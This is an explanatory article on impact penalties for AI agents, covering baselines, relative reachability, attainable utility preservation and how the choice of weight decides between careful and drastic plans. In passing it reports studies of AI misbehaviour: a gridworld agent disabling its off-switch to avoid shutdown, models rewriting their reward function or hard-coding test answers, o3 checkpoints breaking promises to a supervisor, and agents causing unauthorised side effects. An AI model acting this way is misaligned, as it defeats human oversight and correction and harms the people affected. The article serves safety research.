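# Imperfect impact penalties: how errors in the weight or the measure change what an AI agent is rewarded for doing

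## What is an impact penalty, and what can be wrong with one?

An impact penalty is a term that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward to discourage the agent from changing its surroundings more than its job requires. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent receives a number (the reward) after each action and gradually learns to get more of it. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein set out an early version in 2017. Over the next few years, other researchers turned the idea into formulas and tried them in gridworlds, toy environments about the size of a small board game. The designer has to choose a reference point to compare the agent's effects with, a rule that turns the difference into a number, and a weight for that number relative to the reward for the job. An error in any of these can change which behaviour scores best.

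### What the task reward leaves out

Suppose a designer rewards a robot for getting a box across a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The reward has no term for the vase, so breaking it doesn't lower the robot's reward, but walking around it does because it takes longer. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives this example and another in which an agent removing a computer virus deletes files it had no need to touch. The designer could add a penalty for vases and another for files, but there would always be other side effects to penalize.

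*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the ideal reward into two parts. The first concerns the task, and designers specify it fairly well because they have been thinking about it. The second concerns how the agent should treat its environment whatever the task, and it is hard to specify because it would have to cover everything else that might happen. This difficulty is related to the frame problem in classical AI, the problem of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. An impact penalty is a rough substitute for the second part that penalises change in general, so the designer doesn't have to list what matters.

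The usual reason for penalizing change in general is that the world is not arranged at random. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives three reasons to expect the existing course of events to suit people: human activity has already improved the state of things, it continues to do so, and human preferences evolved to fit conditions on Earth, which is why people want the oxygen that the air contains. A large change made without regard to human preferences will therefore tend to destroy something of value. On this basis, the paper defines catastrophe by how far an agent lowers the value of the outcome from what it would have been without the agent, towards the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences.

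That argument is about tendencies, and many changes are harmless or welcome. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, raised this problem with Krakovna by comparing a butterfly whose wingbeat alters next year's weather with an agent that deliberately steers a hurricane into a major city. Both cause large physical changes, but people would want to penalise only the second. Krakovna replied that a measure containing no information about human preferences probably can't be useful, but that a designer could supply some of that information by choosing which features to use or by weighting the options the measure tracks. The hope is still that "avoid large effects" will be easier to specify than everything people value.

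Current language-model agents still cause the kind of side effects that impact penalties are meant to prevent. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of runs. The figure was 12.8% among runs that achieved the requested goal, so rewarding only the goal would have given those runs full marks despite the damage. Ambiguous instructions made the problem worse, but the models also caused damage in 8.4% of cases where the instructions were clear and the trap lay in the structure of the task. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents with command-line access, uses the term "harmful success" for achieving the goal while causing damage.

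### The general form

In reinforcement learning, a *state* is a complete description of the environment at one moment, such as where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. An *action* is what the agent does in one time step, and the available actions usually include a no-op, which means doing nothing. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1 now. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward, both immediate and later, that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible.

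With these terms, nearly every proposal fits one pattern:

penalised score = task reward − λ × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d is the deviation measure, which turns the difference between two states into a number, and λ is the weight. The baseline is the state that the designer compares the agent's results with.

Subtracting a penalty for irreversible changes, rather than forbidding them, lets an agent make such a change when the reward is large enough. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an omelette, which an agent cannot make without breaking eggs. A ban would rule out the omelette however much the cook wanted it. With a penalty and a sensible λ, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the second or two that the robot saves by walking through the vase is too small a gain to outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

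The literature uses three main baselines:

- The **starting state** is the environment as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction from the start** is the state the environment would be in now if the agent had done nothing throughout.
- **Inaction from the previous step**, or stepwise inaction, is the state the environment would be in now if the agent had behaved exactly as it did until its last action and had then done nothing.

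Suppose that ten minutes into the robot's run, a person has eaten a sandwich and the robot has moved a chair. A penalty measured against the starting state counts both the missing sandwich and the moved chair as deviations. A penalty measured against inaction from the start doesn't count the sandwich, because the person would have eaten it anyway, but it counts the chair for as long as it stays where the robot put it. A penalty measured against inaction from the previous step counts the chair once, when the robot moves it. The first baseline can give the agent a reason for interference, such as taking the sandwich away, and the second can give it a reason for offsetting, such as putting the chair back even when moving it was the job.

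Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, interpret each baseline as a different assumption about how the world comes to suit people. The starting-state baseline assumes that somebody has already arranged the world well. The inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way will arrange it well if the agent doesn't interfere. The stepwise baseline assumes that people and other processes keep rearranging it in response to what the agent does.

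The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects if the comparison is made straight after the action. For example, if the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase falls off two steps later, the vase is still intact when the comparison is made. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two simulated futures, one starting from the state after the action and the other from the state after a no-op. In both, the agent does nothing from then on.

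### Relative reachability and attainable utility

The simplest deviation measure is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum with the first irreversible act, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in a gridworld where a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting arrangement, so both receive the full penalty, and agents with this measure took the short route under all three baselines.

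Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed instead, looks at every state the agent might want to get to. Write reach(x, y) for how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. If the best route takes n steps, this is γⁿ, with a discount factor that the designer sets separately for this purpose; if no route exists, it is 0. For current state s, baseline state b and a set S of possible states,

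d(s, b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(reach(b, y) − reach(s, y), 0), summed over all y in S.

In words, it is the average loss of reachability, with gains counted as zero.

In a simple example, the robot is on the left or the right of the room and the vase is whole or broken, which gives four states. With γ = 1, a state's reachability is 1 if the robot can get there and 0 if it can't, however many steps it takes. If the robot had done nothing, it would be on the left with a whole vase and could reach all four states. If it has walked through the vase, it can never again reach the two states with a whole vase, so the reachability of each falls from 1 to 0 and d = (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. If it has walked around the vase, it can still reach all four states, so d = 0. With γ below 1, the measure also includes damage that the robot could repair. At γ = 0.9, the reachability of a state that was one step away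 and is now three steps away falls from 0.9 to 0.729, which adds 0.171 to the sum.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, replaces "which states can the agent reach?" with "how well could the agent pursue various other goals?" The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, each with its own action value Qᵢ. The penalty on action a in state s is the total change in those values compared with the no-op:

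penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

The size of this sum depends on the arbitrary units of the auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues therefore divide it by a scaling term, for which one choice is the agent's total prospects after doing nothing:

scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

AUP score = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Suppose two auxiliary goals, keeping a factory floor clean and painting vases, have values of 10 and 5 if the agent does nothing. Opening a tin of paint in the middle of the floor lowers the first to 8 and raises the second to 6. The penalty is 2 + 1 = 3, the scale is 10 + 5 = 15, and the ratio is 3/15 = 0.2. At λ = 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the agent's reward for the action is its task reward minus about 0.13.

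The improvement in vase painting counts against the agent here because Turner and colleagues designed the measure to penalise gains in ability as well as losses. This looks perverse, but a measure that penalised only losses would not penalise the agent for avoiding shutdown. If the designers are about to switch the agent off, avoiding shutdown leaves it far better able to pursue almost any goal than doing nothing would.

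The auxiliary goals need not resemble what people care about. Turner and colleagues usually generated thirty at random, and found that as few as five were enough. Their explanation is that the prospects for very different goals tend to rise and fall together, so protecting the prospects for some arbitrary goals protects those for many others. They showed this in gridworlds, which leaves open how far it carries over to richer environments.

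### Miscalibration and mismeasurement

Errors in the penalty come in two kinds. *Miscalibration* is an error in the weight or the scale, with the impact figures themselves correct. *Mismeasurement* is an error in the impact figures. The distinction matters because an agent choosing between plans A and B responds only to

(task reward of A − task reward of B) − λ × (impact of A − impact of B).

If a faulty measure doubles every impact figure, the effect is the same as doubling λ, so the designer can correct it by halving λ. If it adds 3 to every figure, including the figure for doing nothing, the 3 cancels and the agent's choices don't change. Errors that understate one plan's impact relative to the others are harder to correct, because raising λ to restrain that plan also raises the penalty on plans whose impact was measured correctly.

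Miscalibration can enter through λ itself. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds the agent earns 1 for reaching its goal, which ends the episode and with it every prospect of pursuing the auxiliary goals. The penalty then equals the scale, the ratio is 1, and the agent scores 1 − λ for finishing. With λ above 1 it never finishes. The units of the task reward are another source. Turner and colleagues prove that a designer who multiplies the task reward by some constant must multiply λ by the same constant to keep the agent's behaviour unchanged, so a change of units with no change of λ miscalibrates a penalty that was right before. The AUP scaling term matters too, because a denominator half as large doubles the penalty. (It also varies from state to state. An error in it that is larger in some states than in others can misprice one plan against another, and then behaves like mismeasurement.)

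The baseline can make a penalty mismeasure impact. Doing nothing is a safe baseline for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues point out that for an agent driving a car on a motorway it probably means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that if the car would crash in the baseline, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee inside it. The deviation measure can also cause errors, because relative reachability, for example, in its basic form gives every state the same weight, although people care far more about some states than others.

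Even when the baseline and measure are both right, the agent can make errors in estimating the measure's value. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, the agent initially assumed that no state could be reached from any other and worked out reachability from the moves it had seen so far, so it treated routes it had not yet discovered as nonexistent. AUP agents have to learn an action value for each auxiliary goal, and those estimates can be wrong in the same way.

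### Three plans

Most of the analysis below uses one small example. An agent can choose among three plans, each with a total task reward and a total impact, in arbitrary units. The agent could be a robot told to clear a blocked drain. The idle plan leaves the drain alone. The careful plan clears it and makes some mess. The drastic plan, which stands in for a catastrophe, tears up the street. It makes the drain run twice as well as the careful plan does, but causes thirteen times as much disruption.

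| Plan | Task reward | Impact | Penalised score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 − 2 × 0 = 0 |
| Careful | 6 | 1 | 6 − 2 × 1 = 4 |
| Drastic | 12 | 13 | 12 − 2 × 13 = −14 |

Without a penalty, the drastic plan scores highest, by a margin of 6. With λ = 2 and correct impact figures, the careful plan scores highest and the drastic plan lowest.

### An agent that picks the best-scoring plan

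To read the table as a forecast, we have to assume that the agent compares the plans open to it and carries out the one with the highest penalised score. Some systems are built to do this. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to language-model agents. A main model proposes several actions and rates them, and a group of overseers, such as smaller models, rates the same actions. The penalty on an action is the total difference between the overseers' ratings of it and their ratings of a cautious default. The system then takes the action for which the main model's rating minus λ times the penalty is largest. The assumption therefore holds even if no model in the system has learned to maximise this score.

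The assumption is much less secure for a system that has only been trained on the score, and Turner is one of its best-known critics. In 2022 Turner argued that reward reinforces whatever computations led to it, but that this alone does not make reward the trained system's goal. Turner has since added that warning to earlier writing on AUP, which had treated reward functions as if they specified goals. A later post, *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, defends the position against the many reports of language models cheating on tests. Turner writes that a model that hard-codes the expected answers has found an unintended solution, which is different from seeking the reward signal for its own sake. In an Anthropic experiment designed to tempt its model Claude into rewriting its own reward function, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

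In the same post, Turner partly retreats from one of the 2022 arguments, which was that a system was unlikely to start seeking reward early in training because it had no concept of reward yet. Language models have that concept before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen it. A reply to the post goes further, arguing that models such as OpenAI's o3 already optimise for reward in a weak sense, because they try to "solve the task" as they understand it, and their understanding is closer to what earns reward than to what people meant.

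The warning does not change how plans rank, because the ranking under a given λ and measure does not depend on what the agent is trying to achieve. If a system computes the scores and picks the plan with the highest one, the ranking predicts its behaviour. For a trained network, the ranking predicts which behaviour training will strengthen if the network tries it. A network that never tries the drastic plan during training may never learn it, however well that plan would score.

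How closely trained models come to resemble the optimising agent is an empirical question. The best recent evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. The researchers took checkpoints from a training run of o3 that included no safety training and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's output, rewards finishing the task by any means, and the other learned that it rewards honesty. Each copy then faced a coding job that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. At an early checkpoint, the copy trained to believe the grader rewards finishing broke the promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the other copy. Late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%. Acting on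 beliefs about a grader falls short of maximising a reward signal for its own sake, so the result does not refute Turner. But more training on reward made this model's conduct depend more on what it believed would score well, and to that extent the assumption of an optimising agent became a better approximation.

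## How does the weight decide which plan the agent picks?

The penalty subtracts λ from a plan's score for each unit of impact, so an agent that carries out the best-scoring plan accepts more impact only when the extra task reward is at least λ times the extra impact. A designer therefore needs only the plans' rewards and impacts to calculate the weights at which the agent changes from one plan to another.

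### The switching rule

Suppose that plan B has both more task reward and more impact than plan A. Since only these differences affect the choice, B scores higher when

extra reward of B > λ × extra impact of B

Dividing both sides by the extra impact, which is positive, gives the switching rule:

B beats A when λ < (extra reward of B) / (extra impact of B)

The ratio on the right is the switching weight for the pair. At exactly that weight the two plans tie, and above it A scores higher. (If B has more reward and no more impact, B wins at every weight.)

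The three-plan example has three pairs to compare:

| Lower-impact plan | Higher-impact plan | Extra reward | Extra impact | Switching weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Careful | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Idle | Drastic | 12 | 13 | 0.92 |
| Careful | Drastic | 6 | 12 | 0.5 |

With λ above 6, the robot leaves the drain blocked. Between 0.5 and 6, the safe range, it clears the drain carefully, and below 0.5 it tears up the street. The 0.92 in the middle row has no effect on what the robot does, because just below that weight the drastic plan scores higher than the idle one but still lower than the careful one. At λ = 0.8, for example, the idle plan scores 0, the careful plan 5.2 and the drastic plan 1.6.

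A designer who chose λ = 2 would have a fair amount of room for error. The weight would have to triple before the robot stopped working, or fall to a quarter of its value before the robot tore up the street. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, note that too high a weight gives an agent that does nothing, while too low a weight gives one that may cause large unintended effects. Too high a weight is easier to correct, because the designer will soon notice that the robot does nothing and can lower the weight, whereas raising the weight won't repair a street the robot has already torn up.

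That is a reason to set λ towards the top of the range. The careful plan beats the drastic one by 12λ − 6, which grows from 18 at λ = 2 to 54 at λ = 5. But its lead over the idle plan is 6 − λ, which shrinks from 4 to 1. A designer who wants more protection against the drastic plan has to accept a greater risk that a small error will leave the drain blocked.

### What happens to the choice as the weight falls

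Real agents have many more than three plans. In *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, TurnTrout (2020) proved several results about how the best-scoring plan changes with the weight, for any finite number of plans. TurnTrout is the username of Alexander Turner, the first author of the AUP gridworld study. The post divides impact by a number R instead of multiplying it by λ, so R = 1/λ and a larger R means a weaker penalty. The results below are in terms of λ.

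The post illustrates them with a choice of odd jobs, where money stands for task reward and hours stand for impact. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, a newspaper route pays $45 for four hours, and tending a garden pays $15 for one hour. Here λ is what an hour of the worker's time is worth. Someone who values an hour at more than $20 should stay at home, and below that figure mowing is worthwhile. The newspaper route becomes the best job only when an hour is worth less than $8.33, because it pays $25 more than mowing but takes three more hours. The route's average pay of $11.25 an hour doesn't set this threshold, since someone who values an hour at $11.25 gains $8.75 by mowing and nothing by delivering papers. Gardening is never the best job, because mowing pays more for the same time.

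On a graph with λ along the bottom and the penalised score up the side, each plan is a straight line. The line starts at the plan's task reward, where λ = 0, and slopes downwards more steeply the greater the plan's impact. At any λ, the agent picks the plan whose line is highest.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a plan beats any one rival only on one side of a single switching weight. The weights at which it beats every rival therefore form at most one interval, which is TurnTrout's result. As λ falls, the agent moves to plans with more reward and more impact and never returns to one it has left. Once λ is low enough for the drain robot to pick the drastic plan, lowering λ further can't make it return to the careful one.

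When the weight λ is high enough, the agent picks a plan with the least possible impact, and the most rewarding one if there are several. As λ approaches zero, it picks the plan with the most task reward, whatever the impact. TurnTrout concludes that a low-impact agent is a plain reward maximiser in this limit. So even a penalty that measures impact correctly gives no protection if its weight is small enough.

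TurnTrout also proved that the agent gains less extra reward per unit of added impact as it accepts more impact. Each time it moves to a more rewarding plan, it takes the extra reward that adds the least impact per unit, and the next plan has to improve on that one. This is why the agent didn't choose the newspaper route until the weight fell to $8.33, instead of $11.25. In the drain example, the robot would choose the drastic plan at any weight below 0.92 if there were no careful plan, but with the careful plan available it does so only below 0.5. If the robot's drain rods broke and the careful plan became impossible, a robot with λ = 0.8 would go from clearing the drain to tearing up the street, although neither the weight nor the drastic plan had changed. Naiff and Goel warn that the safe range may be unstable, and losing a careful plan is one way this can happen.

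### A buffer between acceptable plans and catastrophes

A designer could find every plan's interval by starting with the lowest-impact plan, finding the plan that overtakes it at the highest λ, and repeating from there. The work grows with the square of the number of plans, and a capable agent has too many plans for this to be practical. TurnTrout therefore looked for a condition that doesn't require listing the plans and that guarantees a gap between the weight at which the agent becomes useful and the weight at which a catastrophic plan could first score best.

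Analyzing a single acceptable plan doesn't give a useful guarantee, because another plan may be almost identical, and the switching weight between them can then be extremely small. If a computer stores the rewards as 32-bit numbers, two of them may differ by only one part in ten million, so the designer might need a minute λ to be sure that the better plan wins. The solution is to consider a whole band of acceptable plans and not worry about which one the agent picks.

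Suppose task reward runs from 0 to 1 and acceptable plans earn between u_low and u_high. Excluding plans that have both lower reward and higher impact than some alternative, suppose also that no plan in this reward range has an impact above I_ok and that every catastrophe has an impact of at least I_cat. Applying the switching rule twice then gives the condition.

The best acceptable plan earns at least u_high − u_low more than any plan below the band, and has at most I_ok more impact. It therefore beats all of those plans once λ is below (u_high − u_low)/I_ok. A catastrophe earns at most 1 more than a plan with no impact, and has at least I_cat more impact, so it cannot score best until λ is below 1/I_cat. If the first of these weights is larger than the second, every weight between them is safe. The ratio between them is

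(I_cat / I_ok) × (u_high − u_low)

TurnTrout says there is a buffer of α if this ratio is at least 1 + α. In the post's example, every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ by 0.3 in reward. The ratio is 10 × 0.3 = 3, so the buffer is 2. If the reasonable plans have an impact of at most 1, the agent is doing acceptable work by the time λ falls to 0.3, and it cannot pick a catastrophe until λ falls below 0.1.

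The post's Theorem 11 includes a sharper version that compares the catastrophe with an acceptable plan instead of an idle one. If the worst acceptable plan earns 0.4, a catastrophe can earn at most 0.6 more and its impact must be at least 9 higher, so the agent can't pick it until λ is below 0.6/9, or about 0.067. The ratio becomes 0.3/0.067 = 4.5. The post calls this a buffer of 4.5, but it defines the ratio as 1 + α, where α is the buffer, so the buffer is 3.5.

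The sharper condition gives a cautious but correct range of weights for the drain robot. Suppose the designer would accept any plan with a task reward of at least 3. The careful plan earns 6 with an impact of 1, so it beats every plan with a reward below 3 when λ is under (6 − 3)/1 = 3. The drastic plan can win only if λ is under (12 − 3)/(13 − 1) = 0.75. The guaranteed range of 0.75 to 3 lies inside the true range of 0.5 to 6, and to find it the designer needs the exact rewards of only the best acceptable plan and the best plan overall.

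The condition requires task reward to have an upper limit. In a comment on the post, Donald Hobson imagined a plan with an impact of 10^50 and a reward of 10^1000. Under the switching rule, this plan would beat doing nothing at any weight below 10^950. TurnTrout answered that the analysis assumes rewards between 0 and 1, which excludes such a plan. The condition also requires the measure to give every catastrophe a large impact. TurnTrout concedes that a designer's estimate of the ratio between catastrophic and reasonable impacts will be informal, but argues that it at least estimates the right quantity.

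A buffer is a ratio, so a designer can know it without knowing where the safe range of weights lies. A designer who has proved a buffer of 1 and starts at λ = 1 because it's a round number could already be below the whole safe range. TurnTrout suggests fixing the scale with an impact the designer understands, such as the impact of making one paperclip.

### When no weight works

The safe range can be empty even if every impact figure is correct. Suppose that the drain is harder to reach than before, so the careful plan achieves less and makes more mess. Its task reward is now 2 and its impact 4, while the other two plans are unchanged. The penalised scores are as follows:

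| Plan | Task reward | Impact | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 0.9 | Score at λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 2 | 4 | −2 | −1.6 | 0.4 |
| Drastic | 12 | 13 | −1 | 0.3 | 6.8 |

The drastic plan scores higher than the idle plan once λ drops below 12/13, or about 0.92. The careful plan does so only once λ drops below 2/4, or 0.5, and by then the drastic plan scores much higher than both. As the designer lowers the weight, the robot therefore switches directly from doing nothing to tearing up the street.

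When the idle plan has zero reward and zero impact, the careful plan is best at some weight only if it earns more reward per unit of impact than the drastic plan does. In the original example, it earned 6 per unit against the drastic plan's 0.92. Here it earns 0.5 and the drastic plan still earns 0.92, so the range of weights that make the careful plan best is empty. The drastic plan causes over three times as much impact as the careful plan, but it also earns six times as much reward. TurnTrout's simpler condition correctly gives no guarantee in this case, because the impact ratio is 13/4 and the careful plan's reward is 2/12 of the maximum, so their product can be no more than about 0.54, below the 1 needed for any gap.

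Naiff and Goel compare the trade-off between value and impact to the trade-off between return and risk in investment. They suggest that an agent should avoid plans off the efficient frontier, meaning those for which some alternative is better on one count and no worse on the other. The careful plan is on that frontier, since neither of the other plans offers as much reward for as little impact. Even so, a penalty with a single weight never selects it, although a hard limit of 5 on impact would.

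### How narrow the safe range might be

The range of weights that makes the robot pick the careful plan can be so narrow that a designer could easily miss it. If the careful plan had a task reward of 4 and an impact of 4, the robot would pick it only when λ was between 0.89 and 1. A designer who lowered the weight from 1.05 to 0.85 would see the robot go from doing nothing to tearing up the street.

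Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give this as a reason to distrust the obvious way of choosing a weight, which is to start with one so large that the AI does nothing and reduce it until the AI does something useful. Because designers have little idea of the right value, they have little idea how quickly to approach it. They might reduce the weight a million times while the AI does nothing, then skip the useful weights and reach a dangerous one on the next step. The paper illustrates this with two dials, one with a wide zone between "does nothing" and "dangerous", which is what people tend to imagine, and one with almost none.

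They offer this as a possibility and don't estimate how likely it is. Under the switching rule, the useful range is narrow when the acceptable plans earn only slightly more reward per unit of impact than the best catastrophic plan, and wide when they earn much more. Which case designers should expect depends on the task and the measure, so they can't settle the worry by looking at the weight alone.

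Armstrong and Levinstein regard a different problem as the central one. If people can tell that an AI has done something, the news itself may have large effects. People might report and comment on it, and it might influence economic policy or the future development of AI. An agent able to predict these effects would have to count them, so even a modest, useful action would have a large impact. The agent could avoid a large impact only by doing nothing, so there would be no safe weight.

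The drain example shows how this would close the safe range. Suppose that doing anything at all adds F to a plan's impact, because people notice and react. The careful plan then has an impact of 1 + F and the drastic plan 13 + F. The robot still switches between these plans at a weight of 0.5, since F affects both equally. But the idle plan doesn't incur F, so the weight above which the robot prefers idling to the careful plan falls from 6 to 6/(1 + F). With F = 5, the safe range shrinks to between 0.5 and 1, and with F = 11 it disappears. A designer who looked only at the difference in impact between the careful and drastic plans would miss the problem, because that difference is 12 whatever the value of F.

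Lindner and colleagues describe a similar problem in chaotic environments, where a small disturbance can grow into large changes. If ordinary movement alters next month's weather, a penalty that counts this change will apply to nearly everything the agent does. The agent then does nothing unless the weight is very small, and a penalty with so small a weight may be too weak to prevent real damage. They add that the effect depends on which actions the environment is sensitive to, since a large penalty on moving stops an agent from doing almost any job, but one on firing a weapon rarely interferes with its work.

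Both difficulties come from the impact figures of useful plans, so the remedies have to lower those figures relative to those of catastrophes. Armstrong and Levinstein propose counting only effects that the AI could predict. In their example, an AI gives a voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, which changes the voter's mood and the result of a very close election. They want the measure to treat this enormous effect as small because nobody could have foreseen it.

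For effects that the AI can predict, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting its intended output from the penalty. Suppose the AI's job is to send a message. The designers arrange for a random message to go out if the AI fails to switch on, so that any given message could have appeared without it. They then compare a world in which the AI sent the message with a world in which the same message appeared by chance. The message's effects are the same in both worlds, so the penalty covers only what the AI did by other means. Because the penalty no longer restrains what the message contains, Armstrong and Levinstein call this an "unsafe output channel".

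### The range found in gridworlds

In their AUP experiments, Turner and colleagues varied the weight, λ, for a model-free agent, which learns action values by trial and error instead of planning with a model of its environment. The agent learned for 6,000 episodes of at most 20 steps each. They used five small levels, each designed to encourage a particular kind of bad behaviour. In Options, for example, the quickest route to the goal pushes a crate permanently into a corner, and in Damage it runs into a person pacing back and forth. At the default λ of 0.67, the agent achieved the best possible outcome in four of the five levels.

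The results at both extremes match the switching rule's predictions. An ordinary learning agent with no penalty (λ = 0) pushed the crate into the corner and ran into the person. The switching weight between finishing and doing nothing is 1, so the AUP agent never reached its goal at any weight above 1. Dividing by the scaling term keeps this upper limit at 1 whatever the auxiliary goals turn out to be, which reduces the designer's uncertainty about which weight to start with.

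The lower end of the range appeared in Options, where the agent began to push the crate into the corner again at small values of λ. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which includes the study, concludes that a designer can reduce the risk of deploying an agent that isn't conservative enough by decreasing λ until the agent behaves effectively. The original paper qualified this claim with "seemingly." Armstrong and Levinstein thought lowering λ this way was unsafe, but it worked in these levels.

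It worked partly because the agent gains so little from the damage. In Options, both routes lead to the same reward of 1, and the shorter route only gets the agent there sooner. The discount factor was 0.996, so each step saved is worth about 0.4% of the reward. A companion post, *Attainable Utility Preservation*, explains that wedging the crate in the corner reduces the agent's control over the future much more than going around it does. Because the extra reward is tiny and the extra impact is substantial, the switching weight is small and the safe range is wide. The drastic plan for the drain doubles the task reward, and the range could be much narrower for an agent with a plan like that. The gridworld results therefore show that a usable range can exist, but they are weak evidence of how wide it would be where a catastrophe brings a large reward.

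The values of λ are also specific to the measure. In the same experiments, the relative reachability agent used λ = 0.2, the value needed to match earlier work. It wasn't necessarily less cautious than an AUP agent at λ = 0.67, because the two penalties measure impact in different units.

Correction, the level the agent failed, shows a limit to what adjusting the weight can achieve. The agent will be switched off after two steps unless it disables its off-switch, and it can reach the goal only by disabling it. The designers want it to leave the switch alone, but the model-free agent left it alone only when λ was above 1, when reaching the goal was no longer worthwhile.

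The fault lay in the comparison with doing nothing. The model-free penalty compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step and then pursuing each auxiliary goal as well as possible, which usually means disabling the switch one step later. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch immediately has a value of 250 and disabling it a step later has a value of 249, so the unscaled penalty is 1. If the penalty compared disabling the switch with being shut down, it would be 250. When they gave the agent a model of its environment and had it compare outcomes nine steps ahead, assuming it did nothing after the first step, it left the switch alone at the default λ of 0.67.

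## Why does a fixed penalty lose force as task reward grows?

The drain robot's safe range of weights, 0.5 to 6, depends on both its task rewards and its impacts. If the rewards rise while the impacts stay the same, the whole range moves up, and an unchanged weight can fall below it.

### Multiplying the rewards

Suppose every task reward in the three-plan example grows by a factor of k. The careful plan then earns 6k and the drastic plan 12k, while their impacts remain 1 and 13. By the switching rule, the robot idles when λ is above 6k, and it prefers the drastic plan to the careful plan when λ is below (12k − 6k)/(13 − 1) = 0.5k. The safe range is therefore 0.5k to 6k, and a weight of 2 falls below it once k exceeds 4.

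| Plan | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 3 | Score at k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 6 − 2 = 4 | 18 − 2 = 16 | 30 − 2 = 28 |
| Drastic | 12 − 26 = −14 | 36 − 26 = 10 | 60 − 26 = 34 |

At k = 3 the robot still clears the drain carefully, but the careful plan's margin over the drastic one has shrunk from 18 to 6. At k = 5 the robot tears up the street. The drastic plan's penalty is 24 higher in every column, while its extra reward grows from 6 to 30.

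The top of the safe range is twelve times the bottom, so one fixed weight can work for a set of jobs if their rewards differ by less than a factor of twelve. A weight of 2, for example, works for any k between 1/3 and 4. If rewards vary more, the designer needs different weights for different jobs.

Multiplying λ by k as well restores the original choice, as Turner and colleagues proved for AUP. The same proposition shows that adding a constant to the reward for every step leaves the agent's best behaviour unchanged. A higher reward therefore weakens the penalty when it widens the gap between plans, but not when every plan receives it equally.

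### Larger units, longer operation and more jobs

Growth in task reward is easiest to handle when it comes from a change of units. A designer who starts counting reward in cents instead of dollars multiplies it by 100, and can multiply the penalty weight λ by 100 too.

Task reward also grows when the robot operates for longer, which is easier to miss because nobody edits the reward function. Suppose the robot earns 6 for each day the drain runs after a careful clearing and 12 for each day after a rebuild, but incurs the penalty only once, when it does the work. In a one-day trial, λ = 2 produces careful work. On a five-day job, the scores match the k = 5 column, and the robot tears up the street. If the job has no end date and the discount factor is 0.99 per day, a reward of 1 a day is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in total, so the safe range for λ is 50 to 600.

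A similar dependence appears in safe reinforcement learning, even though the designer specifies exactly which states are unsafe and penalises the agent for entering them, so nothing is mismeasured. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) gives a formula for a sufficient penalty that depends on the reward, the discount rate and how the environment responds to actions. In one of its examples, the agent's values were safe everywhere only with a penalty of 111, about a hundred times the reward. *ROSARL* (2023) shows that the smallest sufficient penalty also depends on the size of the environment and how much control the agent has over where it ends up. An agent that might get stuck waiting on the safe route will enter the unsafe state to escape the delay, unless the penalty outweighs the reward it would lose by waiting.

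More instances of the task can be worse than either, depending on what happens to the impacts. Suppose the street has n blocked drains. If every drain needs its own excavation, the rewards and impacts of both plans rise n-fold and the safe range stays at 0.5 to 6. But suppose one excavation, with an impact of 13, serves them all. Careful work then earns 6n with an impact of n, and the drastic plan earns 12n with an impact of 13. The drastic plan beats careful work when

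λ < 6n / (13 − n)

At λ = 2 this happens from the fourth drain onwards, where careful work scores 16 and the excavation 22. The designer can raise λ, but only to 6, because above that the robot leaves every drain blocked. With seven drains the excavation beats careful work at any weight below 7, so no weight is safe. (Greater capability can also raise the payoff of dangerous plans alone, a separate problem that comes up later.)

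### The most that a penalty can subtract

The drain example allows measured impact of any size, but several proposed measures have a maximum. Relative reachability averages losses that each lie between 0 and 1, so the penalty for one step is at most λ, however much the agent destroys. This limit and the others below are deduced from the definitions, not found by experiment.

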